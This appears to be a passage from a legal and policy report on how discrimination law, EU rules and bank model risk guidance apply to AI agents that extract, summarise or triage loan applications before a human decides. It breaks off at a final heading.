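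Workday has lost several further rulings in 2026. In June, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that Judge Lin had let claims under California law go ahead, along with a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. The most recent ruling came in July. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law.

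These rulings mostly concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove, and none establishes that the software discriminates. Workday now has evidence to counter the allegations. In November 2026 it asked Judge Lin not to let the case proceed as a class action and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Its best argument is about causation. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's position that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that for most of the people in the group there is no evidence that the challenged features ever scored them.

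Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Equal failure rates for similar applicants in both groups would strongly support Workday's argument. The shared outcomes reveal little about those rates, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert does not supply the missing evidence, because the data contained no ages to analyse and the expert gave no opinion on causation. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

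### SafeRent and scores for tenants

SafeRent sells landlords a score meant to predict whether someone will be a good tenant. *A Home for Digital Equity*, a law review article, describes how two renters, Mary Louis and Ms. Douglas, sued in 2022 on behalf of Black and Hispanic renters who pay with housing vouchers. They alleged that the score relied on credit history and gave no weight to the voucher, through which the government pays much of the rent.

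In July 2023, a federal judge in Massachusetts let the fair housing claims against SafeRent proceed, despite the company's best argument, which was that landlords chose the minimum score and decided whom to accept. The plaintiffs had alleged that landlords received a score and a recommendation but could not see how the algorithm had weighed the information behind them, which left landlords little basis for using their own judgment.

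The case ended without a trial in November 2024, when the judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million in which SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation has validated the score for those applicants. The settlement binds nobody else, and the court assumed in its 2023 ruling that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so the case is modest support for the view that a company that scores people can be sued.

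### CoreLogic and the limits of a vendor's liability

One screening vendor, CoreLogic, did win after a full trial. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had suffered a serious brain injury, to move in with her in Connecticut. Her landlord's manager, WinnResidential, checked him using CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's criminal record search. The property staff saw only "Record(s) Found" and turned him down. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which did not lead to a conviction. He waited more than a year to move in.

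The trial judge ruled that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic. The U.S. Department of Justice, in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, urged the Second Circuit to set that decision aside. In February 2026, the appeals judges agreed that the Act excludes no category of defendant and that a company can be liable without making the final decision. But they ruled for CoreLogic because it was not the proximate cause of the refusal, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for legal liability.

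The judges applied a "first-step" rule, under which a defendant answers only for harm that follows directly from its conduct. It was not enough that CrimSAFE, the tool CoreLogic supplied, foreseeably made housing harder to get. After CoreLogic supplied it, WinnResidential chose which offences mattered, how far back to look, which employees could see the full report, and whether to refuse the applicant. The report included an instruction for staff to "verify the applicability of these records" before applying the landlord's own policy.

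Arroyo also relied on *Staub*. The judges rejected the comparison because CoreLogic had supplied accurate information under criteria the landlord had chosen, and because no evidence at trial showed that WinnResidential was a "mere conduit" for CoreLogic's policies. They did not decide that software can never be the source of bias in someone else's decision.

This ruling is the most favourable one for anyone defending a human in the loop, but it depends heavily on what the humans were able to do. In practice, the leasing agent ignored the instruction to verify the record, and WinnResidential told a state commission that it did not know the facts behind such findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. The judges attributed these choices to the landlord. Researchers who study automation bias would probably give more weight to the landlord's trust in the reports.

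A vendor of credit memos would have a weaker version of CoreLogic's defence. CrimSAFE filtered records by rules the landlord had set, while a language model makes many small choices about relevance that no lender has specified, and its output can be false. The case would help the lender even less, because CoreLogic won by pointing to decisions its customer made afterwards, and a lender that runs an agent and then refuses the loan is responsible for both steps. WinnResidential, whose position was similar to the lender's, settled with Arroyo.

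### From hiring and housing to credit

ECOA makes it unlawful for a creditor to discriminate against an applicant "with respect to any aspect of a credit transaction". The federal regulation implementing it defines a credit transaction to include information requirements and investigation procedures, as well as the standards and terms of the loan. Asking for a payslip, checking it and deciding which files need more scrutiny all seem to fall within that definition. If an agent demands extra documents from applicants because of their national origin, the lender can't defend the demand by saying it was not a decision.

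The law may apply even at the enquiry stage. In *CFPB v. Townstone Financial* (2024), the Seventh Circuit held that ECOA covers lenders that discourage prospective applicants from applying. A lender therefore could not assume that the law ignores people who have not applied, although software that steers loan officers away from some potential borrowers differs somewhat from discouragement, since those people may never hear from the lender.

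It is much less certain that an applicant can use ECOA to challenge unintentional discrimination. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate impact claims. When the Court allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities*, it relied partly on the words "otherwise make unavailable", which refer to the results of an action. Title VII contains similar language. ECOA only forbids creditors to "discriminate", so lenders have a respectable argument that it covers only disparate treatment.

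Applicants can point to the committee reports from 1976, when Congress broadened ECOA, which cited *Griggs* as a guide to how courts should apply the law. Several lower courts have since allowed disparate impact claims under ECOA or assumed they are available. But committee reports carry less weight with today's Supreme Court than they did with the Court that decided *Teal*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its support for these claims in a 2026 rule, which opponents are challenging in court. Chang notes that a 2025 executive order also directed federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority, though private plaintiffs can still sue.

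An applicant's legal options therefore depend heavily on the type of loan. Mortgage applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act unless the Supreme Court or Congress changes the law. Applicants for credit cards or restaurant loans usually have only ECOA and state law. If a lender's AI agent overlooks second jobs more often in one group's files, a mortgage applicant in that group has a recognised claim, but a restaurant owner with the same missing income may not.

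*Teal* would also need adapting to credit. Its reasoning rests on Title VII's protection of "any individual", and ECOA's "any applicant" is similar enough to make the argument plausible. But the Connecticut employees lost all chance of promotion when they failed the test, while an applicant on the slow track may still get a loan. A court might apply *Teal* to an agent that closes files but not to one that only delays them. ECOA's words "any aspect" support a claim based on delay, because a slower and more intrusive process is worse treatment even for people who eventually get the loan.

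Vendors are better protected in credit than in hiring. ECOA defines a creditor as someone who regularly extends or arranges credit, or who takes over a loan and participated in the decision to make it. The definition does not include the words "any agent", on which Mobley's case against Workday depends, so an applicant would probably have to sue the lender rather than the vendor. The EU's highest court took a different approach in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which treated a credit score as a decision in itself if a lender draws strongly on it.

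An applicant also has to discover that she has grounds to sue. Claims Journal reports that lawsuits over AI in hiring have been rare partly because many applicants don't know when employers use it. A borrower would not learn from her denial notice that an agent had missed her second job. Federal rules require lenders to keep, for 25 months, the information they used to evaluate a consumer application, which seems to include the agent's memo. The rules do not clearly cover the agent's instructions, the model version or the file's place in the queue, which the borrower would need in order to show that the memo was part of a pattern.

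## What regulators and legislators say about proxies, intermediaries and unintended disparities

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under ECOA, has adopted the lenders' position on the question the Supreme Court left open. Since July 21, 2026, its Regulation B has stated that the Act does not provide for the "effects test", an older name for disparate impact. For nearly fifty years before that, the regulation said that Congress had intended the test to apply to credit.

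The change matters for the upstream limit because much of the harm an agent could do, such as overlooking second jobs, involves no intent.

### How the Bureau reads the Act

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the notice that changed the regulation, rests mainly on the lenders' argument that ECOA's wording does not refer to the consequences of an action. The Bureau's best comparison is the age discrimination law, which has one paragraph that refers to consequences and another that doesn't. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the first, which covers actions that "adversely affect" a worker's status. But most of the justices agreed that the second, a plain ban on discriminating because of age, does not allow them. The Bureau thinks ECOA resembles the plain ban.

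The Fair Housing Act is a harder case for the Bureau. Its section on home loans also makes it unlawful simply "to discriminate" because of race, yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that this section allows disparate impact claims. The Bureau answers that the section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, an exemption nobody would need unless considering a neutral factor could otherwise break the law. ECOA's exceptions instead let lenders do what would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status or using age in a scoring system.

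One weakness in this answer is that Congress added the appraiser exemption well after it wrote the ban, as the Bureau concedes in a footnote. The exemption is therefore evidence of how a later Congress understood the earlier words. Elsewhere in the same notice, the Bureau dismisses this kind of evidence when opponents point out that Congress amended ECOA after courts began to allow disparate impact claims and did not rule those claims out.

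Opponents also relied on ECOA's rule for punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was "intentional". This seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau replied that the word might refer to degrees of intent, from recklessness to deliberate malice. On the 1976 committee reports, one of the Bureau's supporters noted that Congress had written the ban itself two years earlier.

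Court rulings do not settle whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, and two have assumed so without deciding. Neither of the first two courts analysed the Act's text, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of their rulings on other grounds.

The Bureau has policy reasons too. It worries that a lender afraid of disparate impact claims will make decisions with race in mind, perhaps by dropping a policy that would expand credit overall because one group would benefit less. It considers such decisions contrary to ECOA's purpose and possibly unconstitutional. It also says liability for unintended effects could burden developers and users of AI models that might widen access to credit.

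### Objections and lawsuits

The Bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. Many opponents argued that disparate impact matters more as lenders adopt AI. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) wrote that inputs that look neutral on their own may become proxies when a model combines them, and that this is harder to see in machine learning than in older scoring formulas. Americans for Financial Reform (2026), an advocacy group, gave automated underwriting as an example of a neutral policy that can unintentionally harm protected groups.

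The CFPB replied that a neutral policy is still unlawful if it is a proxy or pretext for intentional discrimination. That does not address the objection, which concerns proxies nobody chose. The Bureau also made a stronger argument that if Congress did not prohibit unintended effects, an agency cannot prohibit them just because they have become more common. The courts are now considering whether Congress did prohibit them.

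The first lawsuit began on May 27, 2026. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs are two nonprofits and two fair lending consultancies. They allege that the Bureau exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and skipped required procedures, and they challenge the appointment of its acting director. They say in their complaint, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts.

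The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the lawsuit, so it took effect on schedule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides will exchange written arguments until January 12, 2027, and expects the losing side to appeal. It says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the Bureau. The plaintiffs may not get that far, because they first have to show that the rule directly interfered with their core activities. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes proof of injury as the usual obstacle for organisations that sue. The National Fair Housing Alliance says its work on disparate impact in lending will stop because lenders will no longer want its help.

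*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. They challenge the same three changes as the first group: the end of the effects test, a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

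A lender cannot safely ignore disparate impact under ECOA while these cases continue. Applicants can sue without the Bureau's help, and courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out. But ECOA protects a lender that follows a Bureau rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender sued over its AI agent's unintended effects would probably rely on that protection. The applicant could answer that the rule does not prohibit those effects but does not require lenders to cause them either.

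Federal enforcement is much less likely than a private suit. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices many nonbank lenders, also stopped enforcing disparate impact in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

### What federal law still prohibits

Disparate treatment remains illegal in every aspect of a credit transaction, including preparatory work. The official comment on the new rule, printed with the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, still prohibits a neutral criterion that works as a proxy for a protected characteristic if somebody "designed or applied" it intending to help or hurt people on that basis.

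The word "applied" could matter for triage. Suppose a lender, without intending to discriminate, tells its agent to set aside files with foreign transfers, then discovers that this mostly delays immigrants. Managers who keep the instruction because they want fewer immigrant borrowers are intentionally applying a proxy, but the comment probably does not cover managers who keep it because changing it would be a nuisance.

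Lenders wanted to know how much a statistical gap proves, and whether they may still estimate applicants' race from names and addresses to check their own systems. In the rule, the CFPB left the first question to the courts and said the second needed more detailed guidance than a regulation could provide. An answer to the second would have been useful because lenders generally may not ask about race outside home lending, and without estimates they cannot easily tell whether an agent makes more mistakes for one group.

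Regulation B also contains narrower rules that fit upstream tasks well. A lender may not exclude income because it comes from part-time work or a pension, and it may not automatically discount such income without looking at the applicant's circumstances. It may treat income from a second job differently from income from a first. If a lender set up its agent to skip part-time wages, an applicant could challenge that directly, without comparing outcomes across groups. The rule is harder to apply to an agent that occasionally misses a deposit, since nobody excluded the income because it was part-time.

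Another of these rules requires a lender that considers an applicant's credit history to also consider, at her request, information suggesting that the history is misleading. This could include a letter linking three missed payments to a hospital stay. If the agent's memo omits the letter and the underwriter reads only the memo, the lender has arguably broken the rule, regardless of the applicant's race or sex.

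The Bureau's rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage lenders may still have to justify an agent's unequal routing.

Protection is weaker before anyone applies. The ban on discouraging potential applicants now covers only words and images, such as advertisements or chat messages, that the lender knows or has reason to know suggest discrimination. It therefore does not cover software that steers loan officers toward other customers. It can apply to what an agent writes in chats with potential borrowers, and a lender that never reads those messages might have trouble arguing that it had no reason to know what they said.

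Small-business lending will also be harder for outsiders to monitor. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a separate rule in May 2026 removed prices and reasons for denial from the data that small-business lenders must report. Researchers will therefore be unable to use those data to compare a model's reasons with the lender's, as Agarwal and colleagues did with mortgage records.

### The reasons a refused applicant receives

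The April rule does not change the lender's duty to explain a refusal. The notice must give the main reasons the lender actually relied on, and saying only that the applicant failed to meet internal standards is not enough.

The Bureau applied this duty to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its model is too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that a lender may not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if the real reason was more specific. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of where she shopped would have to say more than "purchasing history". The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so it is worth checking a circular's current status before citing it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from ECOA and the regulation, so it does not depend on the circulars.

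That duty to give reasons applies to the decision but not to the work done beforehand. If an agent misses an applicant's second job, the notice can cite her high debt-to-income ratio without mentioning the agent. Still, an underwriter who relied on the general impression left by a negative memo would have to identify which facts justified the refusal, and might find that none did.

Incomplete applications are a bigger gap. Regulation B lets a lender send a notice that lists the missing items, sets a reasonable deadline, and warns that the lender will not consider the application further without them. If the applicant doesn't respond, the lender can close the file without giving reasons. An agent that asks one group for more documents could therefore end more of that group's applications without the lender having to explain any of those outcomes.

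### States that still count effects

State law limits the effect of the federal change. Greenberg Traurig reports that, on the day the Bureau published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. The law firm also lists Illinois among the states whose laws allow disparate-impact claims. Twenty-one state attorneys general had opposed the Bureau's proposal.

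New Jersey has gone furthest in putting this idea in writing. In December 2025, its civil rights agency adopted a detailed disparate impact rule that covers lending as well as jobs and housing. In earlier guidance on algorithms, the agency defined automated tools to include those that automate only part of a human decision, and said that an organisation can be liable for a tool it bought from someone else. Under that approach, having a person make the final decision does not exempt a lender. The Mortgage Bankers Association, which supports human oversight of AI, has challenged the New Jersey rule in court.

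In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. She alleged that Earnest's underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate of former students from each applicant's college, and that Earnest had failed to test the model for such effects. The college default rate is a proxy that a lender might choose for ordinary business reasons. She also objected to a rule that automatically rejected applicants because of their immigration status, and to inaccurate denial notices.

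No court ruled on these claims, and Earnest's model did much more than prepare files. But the automatic rejection worked like triage, since it removed applicants before anyone assessed their finances. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and keep written policies for them.

Other state rules depend on how much a tool contributes to the decision. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, covered a system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision such as a loan, meaning that its output assisted in making the decision and could change the outcome. A credit memo would easily meet both conditions. The law excluded systems meant for a narrow procedural task, which might exempt a simple data extractor. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 while they argued about its scope, so the 2024 wording is more useful for understanding that debate than for determining what lenders must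 do now.

California's privacy regulator chose a test that favours the upstream limit. Its rules on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from January 1, 2027, apply only if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if the person involved knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An underwriter who reads the bank statements satisfies this test, but one who approves whatever the memo implies probably does not.

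The California rules may not apply to most of the information in a consumer loan file, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that financial companies collect under a federal privacy law.

### Europe's exemption for preparatory tasks

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk and sets requirements for their data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. This category covers loans to individuals, so an agent that prepares a company's application would normally fall outside it.

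A system on the high-risk list can avoid that classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also do one of a few limited jobs, such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has finished, or preparing for an assessment. The Act's introductory text gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a procedural task, and indexing, searching and translating documents as examples of preparatory work. The supplier must document why the system qualifies.

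The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Copying a salary from a payslip is not profiling, because it doesn't evaluate the applicant. It is debatable whether a memo that lists the salary, debts and missed payments is profiling, but one that concludes "the applicant manages money poorly" is profiling by any ordinary reading. A triage agent could sort files by document type without profiling anyone, but it would be profiling if it sent people who seem risky to a slow queue.

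This distinction fits the evidence fairly well, since the models that Nghiem and colleagues tested were more consistent when stating facts than when evaluating people. But the exemption works poorly for extraction errors, which can change a decision even though the agent expresses no view of the applicant.

Fraud checks are another gap because the high-risk entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A lender might classify an agent that looks for suspicious deposits as fraud detection. Toles and colleagues found the widest differences on a similar task, when models singled out transfers from senders with non-English names.

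These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for credit systems to December 2, 2027.

### SCHUFA and the score that counted as a decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that seriously affects them if it is based solely on automated processing. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards permits them, or if the person explicitly consents.

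A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its methods only in general terms, treating the weights in its formula as a trade secret. It argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. CoreLogic and Workday have made much the same argument in American courts.

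The EU's highest court rejected the argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection if the bank alone were treated as making a decision. The applicant could not then use these rights against SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the bank could not explain a formula it had never seen. In February 2025, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract, the same court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data.

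*SCHUFA* concerned a score from an outside company, and its reasoning does not fully apply to an agent that the lender runs itself. The gap in legal protection is smaller there because the lender holds both the agent's output and the final decision. But the court looked at what determined the outcome in practice. If underwriters refuse nearly everyone whose memo ends with a negative assessment, an applicant has a good argument that the memo decided her case. To rebut it, the lender would have to show that underwriters regularly reach different conclusions after reading the documents.

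A newer EU consumer credit law makes this argument unnecessary for many loans other than mortgages. From November 20, 2026, applicants are due to have a right to human intervention whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The right lets them ask for an explanation, give their own view and request a review of the decision. They need not prove that software made the decision or that anyone drew strongly on its output.

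### The same three agents under each rule

The table applies these rules to a lender whose underwriters make every final decision. Most entries are predictions, because courts and regulators have hardly begun to consider AI agents limited to upstream tasks.

| Rule | Extractor | Summariser | Triage agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA under the 2026 rule | Covered if it treats groups differently on purpose or automatically drops protected income | Covered if it describes people differently because of race or sex, though intent may be hard to prove | Neutral sorting is allowed unless someone intends it as a proxy |
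| Fair Housing Act (home loans) and New Jersey | Higher error rates for one group can count | Regular omissions that hurt one group can count | Unequal routing can count |
| Colorado's 2024 wording | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task | Probably covered | Covered if the queue can change the outcome |
| California's privacy rules | Outside if the underwriter properly reviews the result | Outside if she also weighs other information | Probably inside if it closes files that nobody reads |
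| EU AI Act | Probably exempt | High-risk if it evaluates the applicant | High-risk if it ranks people, probably exempt if it sorts documents |
| *SCHUFA* | Unlikely to count as a decision | Could count if underwriters nearly always follow its assessment | Could count if the queue largely settles the result |

A lender that wants the lightest regulation would therefore have its agents copy facts and avoid giving opinions. That would remove some risks, but it would not help an applicant who was refused credit because the agent missed their second job. The AI Act and Colorado's 2024 wording would probably both treat that agent as harmless. Disparate impact law could apply if such mistakes happened more often to one group, but someone would first have to count them, and usually only the lender has the files.

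## Whether model risk guidance covers agents that do not decide

Bank examiners can open loan files that rejected applicants and their lawyers may never see. Model risk guidance is one of examiners' main tools for reviewing the software behind those files. Regulators designed it mainly to stop faulty models from losing banks money, but it could also help examiners catch an agent that keeps missing applicants' second jobs.

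In April 2026, US federal regulators replaced their fifteen-year-old model risk guidance with a text that leaves out language model agents. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gave its examiners a separate document that covers them.

### How banks manage models

A bank that follows the guidance keeps an inventory of its models, with enough detail to understand the risks of each. It validates a scoring model before using it by checking that the design makes sense and that the predictions match what borrowers did. Experts also question the model, and they need enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to force changes. Regulators call this "effective challenge". The bank then keeps monitoring the model, because borrowers, products and markets change. It does the same for software it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

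Model inventories, validation and vendor oversight would all suit an agent that extracts applicants' incomes from documents. The inventory would record that the agent's figures go into the scoring model. Validation would compare those figures with the documents, ideally for each group of applicants and type of income. Vendor oversight might be the hardest part, because the vendor can update the language model at any time, and a test of the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

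### Tools that fed other models before 2026

For fifteen years, banks used the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It defined a model as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model had one component to deliver the data and assumptions, a second to turn them into estimates, and a third to report the estimates in a useful form.

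Under this definition, a bank could reasonably have treated an agent that copies incomes into a scoring model as part of that model, because the agent delivers the data. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017. In its copy, the FDIC (2024) tells banks to validate all three components and keep checking that the data are accurate and complete. The Federal Reserve and OCC also told banks to test how a model's results affect other models that use them as inputs.

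A triage agent that gave each file a priority score would probably have counted as a model itself, because the score is a numerical estimate. A written credit memo would not have, because the definition allowed qualitative inputs only if the output was quantitative. A footnote added that banks should subject more qualitative approaches to "a rigorous control process", but it did not describe one.

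The old guidance also covered the people who use models. Banks were supposed to analyse overrides, and according to the FDIC text, a high override rate is a common sign that a model needs revision. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. Underwriters have little reason to complain about memos that save them time, and applicants who might complain don't get to read them.

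### The April 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Language model agents are both generative and agentic, so the exclusion covers their use in all three upstream tasks.

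The new guidance is narrower in other ways. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They no longer count simple arithmetic or fixed rules as models, so a basic program that sorts files by loan size would also fall outside the guidance. They define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general. When a bank wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant may lose a house, while the bank loses only the profit on one loan. The regulators also dropped the 2011 passages on overrides and the three components of a model.

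The guidance still covers the older scoring models that lenders use for decisions, so a large bank has guidance on validating its scoring formula but none written for the agent that supplies the applicant's income. The bank can partly make up for this when it tests the scoring model, because the Federal Reserve says that testing may include a critical assessment of data quality and inputs. It can't do the same for a memo that goes straight to an underwriter, or for an agent that decides which file the underwriter reads first.

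Even a careful validation of the scoring model could miss the agent's mistakes. Suppose a bank makes 8,000 loans in a year, and 80 of them go to people whose incomes the agent understated. The score predicts that 6% of these 80 borrowers will default, but only 4% do, because they earn more than the file shows. The bank sees about 3 defaults where it expected about 5, a difference too small to notice among 8,000 loans. The comparison also leaves out the applicants whom the error pushed below the cutoff, because they never got a loan.

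The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change to national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. The 1997 guidance was written for much simpler technology, but it was specifically about credit and had an appendix on legal compliance as well as financial soundness. The 2026 guidance covers models of every kind and does not mention fair lending. Lenders' duties under ECOA do not depend on either document.

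Opinions on the exclusion differ. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance for allowing responsible innovation, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. That opinion piece agrees that the old framework, built for statistical models, did not suit language models and was slowing careful adoption, but it objects that regulators removed the framework without replacing it.

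### Duties that survive the exclusion

The footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI also says that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls for tools outside the guidance. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) similarly argues that banks must still face the risks even if the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have tools they can apply to AI.

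Regulators' legal powers do not come from the guidance. A bank that ignores SR 26-2 will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, but the Federal Reserve says that regulators may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. If an agent treats applicants differently because of their race, the guidance's footnote about scope does not give the bank a defense.

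In practice, supervisors may be slower to use these powers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that require stronger grounds for criticising banks. Her concern was cybersecurity, but such policies would also make it harder for an examiner to object to an agent only because it looks badly tested.

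The OCC bulletin also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Such a request only collects public comments, so it would not fill the gap by itself.

### The November 2026 framework

On November 4, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin with a framework for examiners. The title follows an executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence", so the term includes software that reads payslips, not just unusually capable systems.

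The framework covers ordinary bank business, including credit decisions. Its sixteen components range from permitted use to internal audit. According to a footnote, the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic AI because the April guidance already deals with other models. The OCC also discloses that it prepared the framework with help from AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it, an arrangement similar to that of lenders that use agents to draft credit memos.

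The framework brings back much of what the April exclusion left out, but as suggestions. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that some model risk principles "may be instructive" for these systems, and that banks may adapt how often they test and how independent the testers are. A bank may record in its inventory what an agent is for, what data it can reach and when a person must step in. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Many banks will probably do so anyway, because the framework shows what an examiner might ask.

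Examiners are to scrutinize important uses more closely. The OCC says a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank transfers to the system, and the degree of human oversight. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model "limited to internal drafting assistance".

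A lender could easily take this example as support for the upstream limit, because a credit memo is an internal draft and the agent that writes it cannot move money or refuse anyone credit.

### Low autonomy and low consequence

The OCC's example is sound for many kinds of drafting. If a model writes a clumsy internal email, someone fixes it and no customer is affected. But an applicant's mortgage may depend on a credit memo, even when the agent that drafts it has no authority to decide.

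The expected harm from extraction errors is easy to write down:

wrongful refusals = files × error rate × share of errors reviewers miss × fall in the chance of approval

An agent with far more autonomy than another can do less lasting harm. Suppose one agent misses some income in 6% of 10,000 loan files, underwriters miss half of these errors, and each uncaught error lowers the chance of approval by 40 percentage points. Then 10,000 × 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 120 people, are denied loans they should have got. Now suppose a second agent makes 10,000 small payments without asking anyone and pays one in every thousand twice. The bank has 10 mistakes to correct, and it can usually get the money back.

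Autonomy affects only one term in the formula, the share of errors that reviewers miss. If the first agent decided alone, nobody would catch its errors and wrongful refusals would double to 240, so the upstream limit prevents half the harm in this example. If underwriters caught only 10% of the errors, which is plausible for omissions given the experiments on human review, 216 people would still be wrongly refused and the limit would make little difference.

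Under the framework, an agent with little autonomy can still be consequential. According to Morrison Foerster, the factors a bank might consider include the consequence of the decision, whether it can be reversed, its impact on customers, and how the system depends on other systems. An examiner who applied all of these would be unlikely to consider a credit memo as low-risk as an email. The danger is that a bank will classify the agent only by what it is allowed to do.

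The table compares agents' risk ratings based on autonomy alone with their ratings based on the wider list of factors. The ratings are estimates, and they do not use the illustrative risk tiers that the OCC's framework also includes.

| Task | Who checks the output before it takes effect? | Can the lender undo a mistake? | Risk by autonomy alone | Risk when the output feeds a credit decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
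| Extraction | Possibly nobody, if the figures go straight into a scoring model | Easily, if someone notices before the decision | Low | High for income and debts, low for details such as a phone number |
| Summarisation | The underwriter, who may not compare it with the documents | Easily before the decision, with difficulty afterwards | Low | Moderate if she reads the documents, high if she relies on the memo |
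| Triage | Often nobody, because the file moves at once | Only partly, because the applicant cannot get the time back | Moderate | High if files on the slow track wait long or go unread |

Triage is the hardest upstream task to describe as only assisting. Morrison Foerster describes a human in the loop as someone who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. An agent that moves a file to the slow track acts before anyone sees the file. At best there is a human *on* the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. Under the framework, that person should have a practical ability to intervene, which an underwriter lacks if she sees only the files that reach her.

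Extraction can have the same problem. An underwriter who approves a loan does not necessarily approve the extracted income figure, but a lender could count her signature as a check on both.

The April guidance would have ranked these agents differently if it had covered them. It bases a model's importance on the model's purpose and on how significant its output is to the bank's decisions, and that significance tends to be greater for larger portfolios. An agent that reads every mortgage application would rank high on both, whether or not it can approve anything. These criteria are arguably the better test for an agent whose output feeds into credit decisions.

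### Better Markets' criticism

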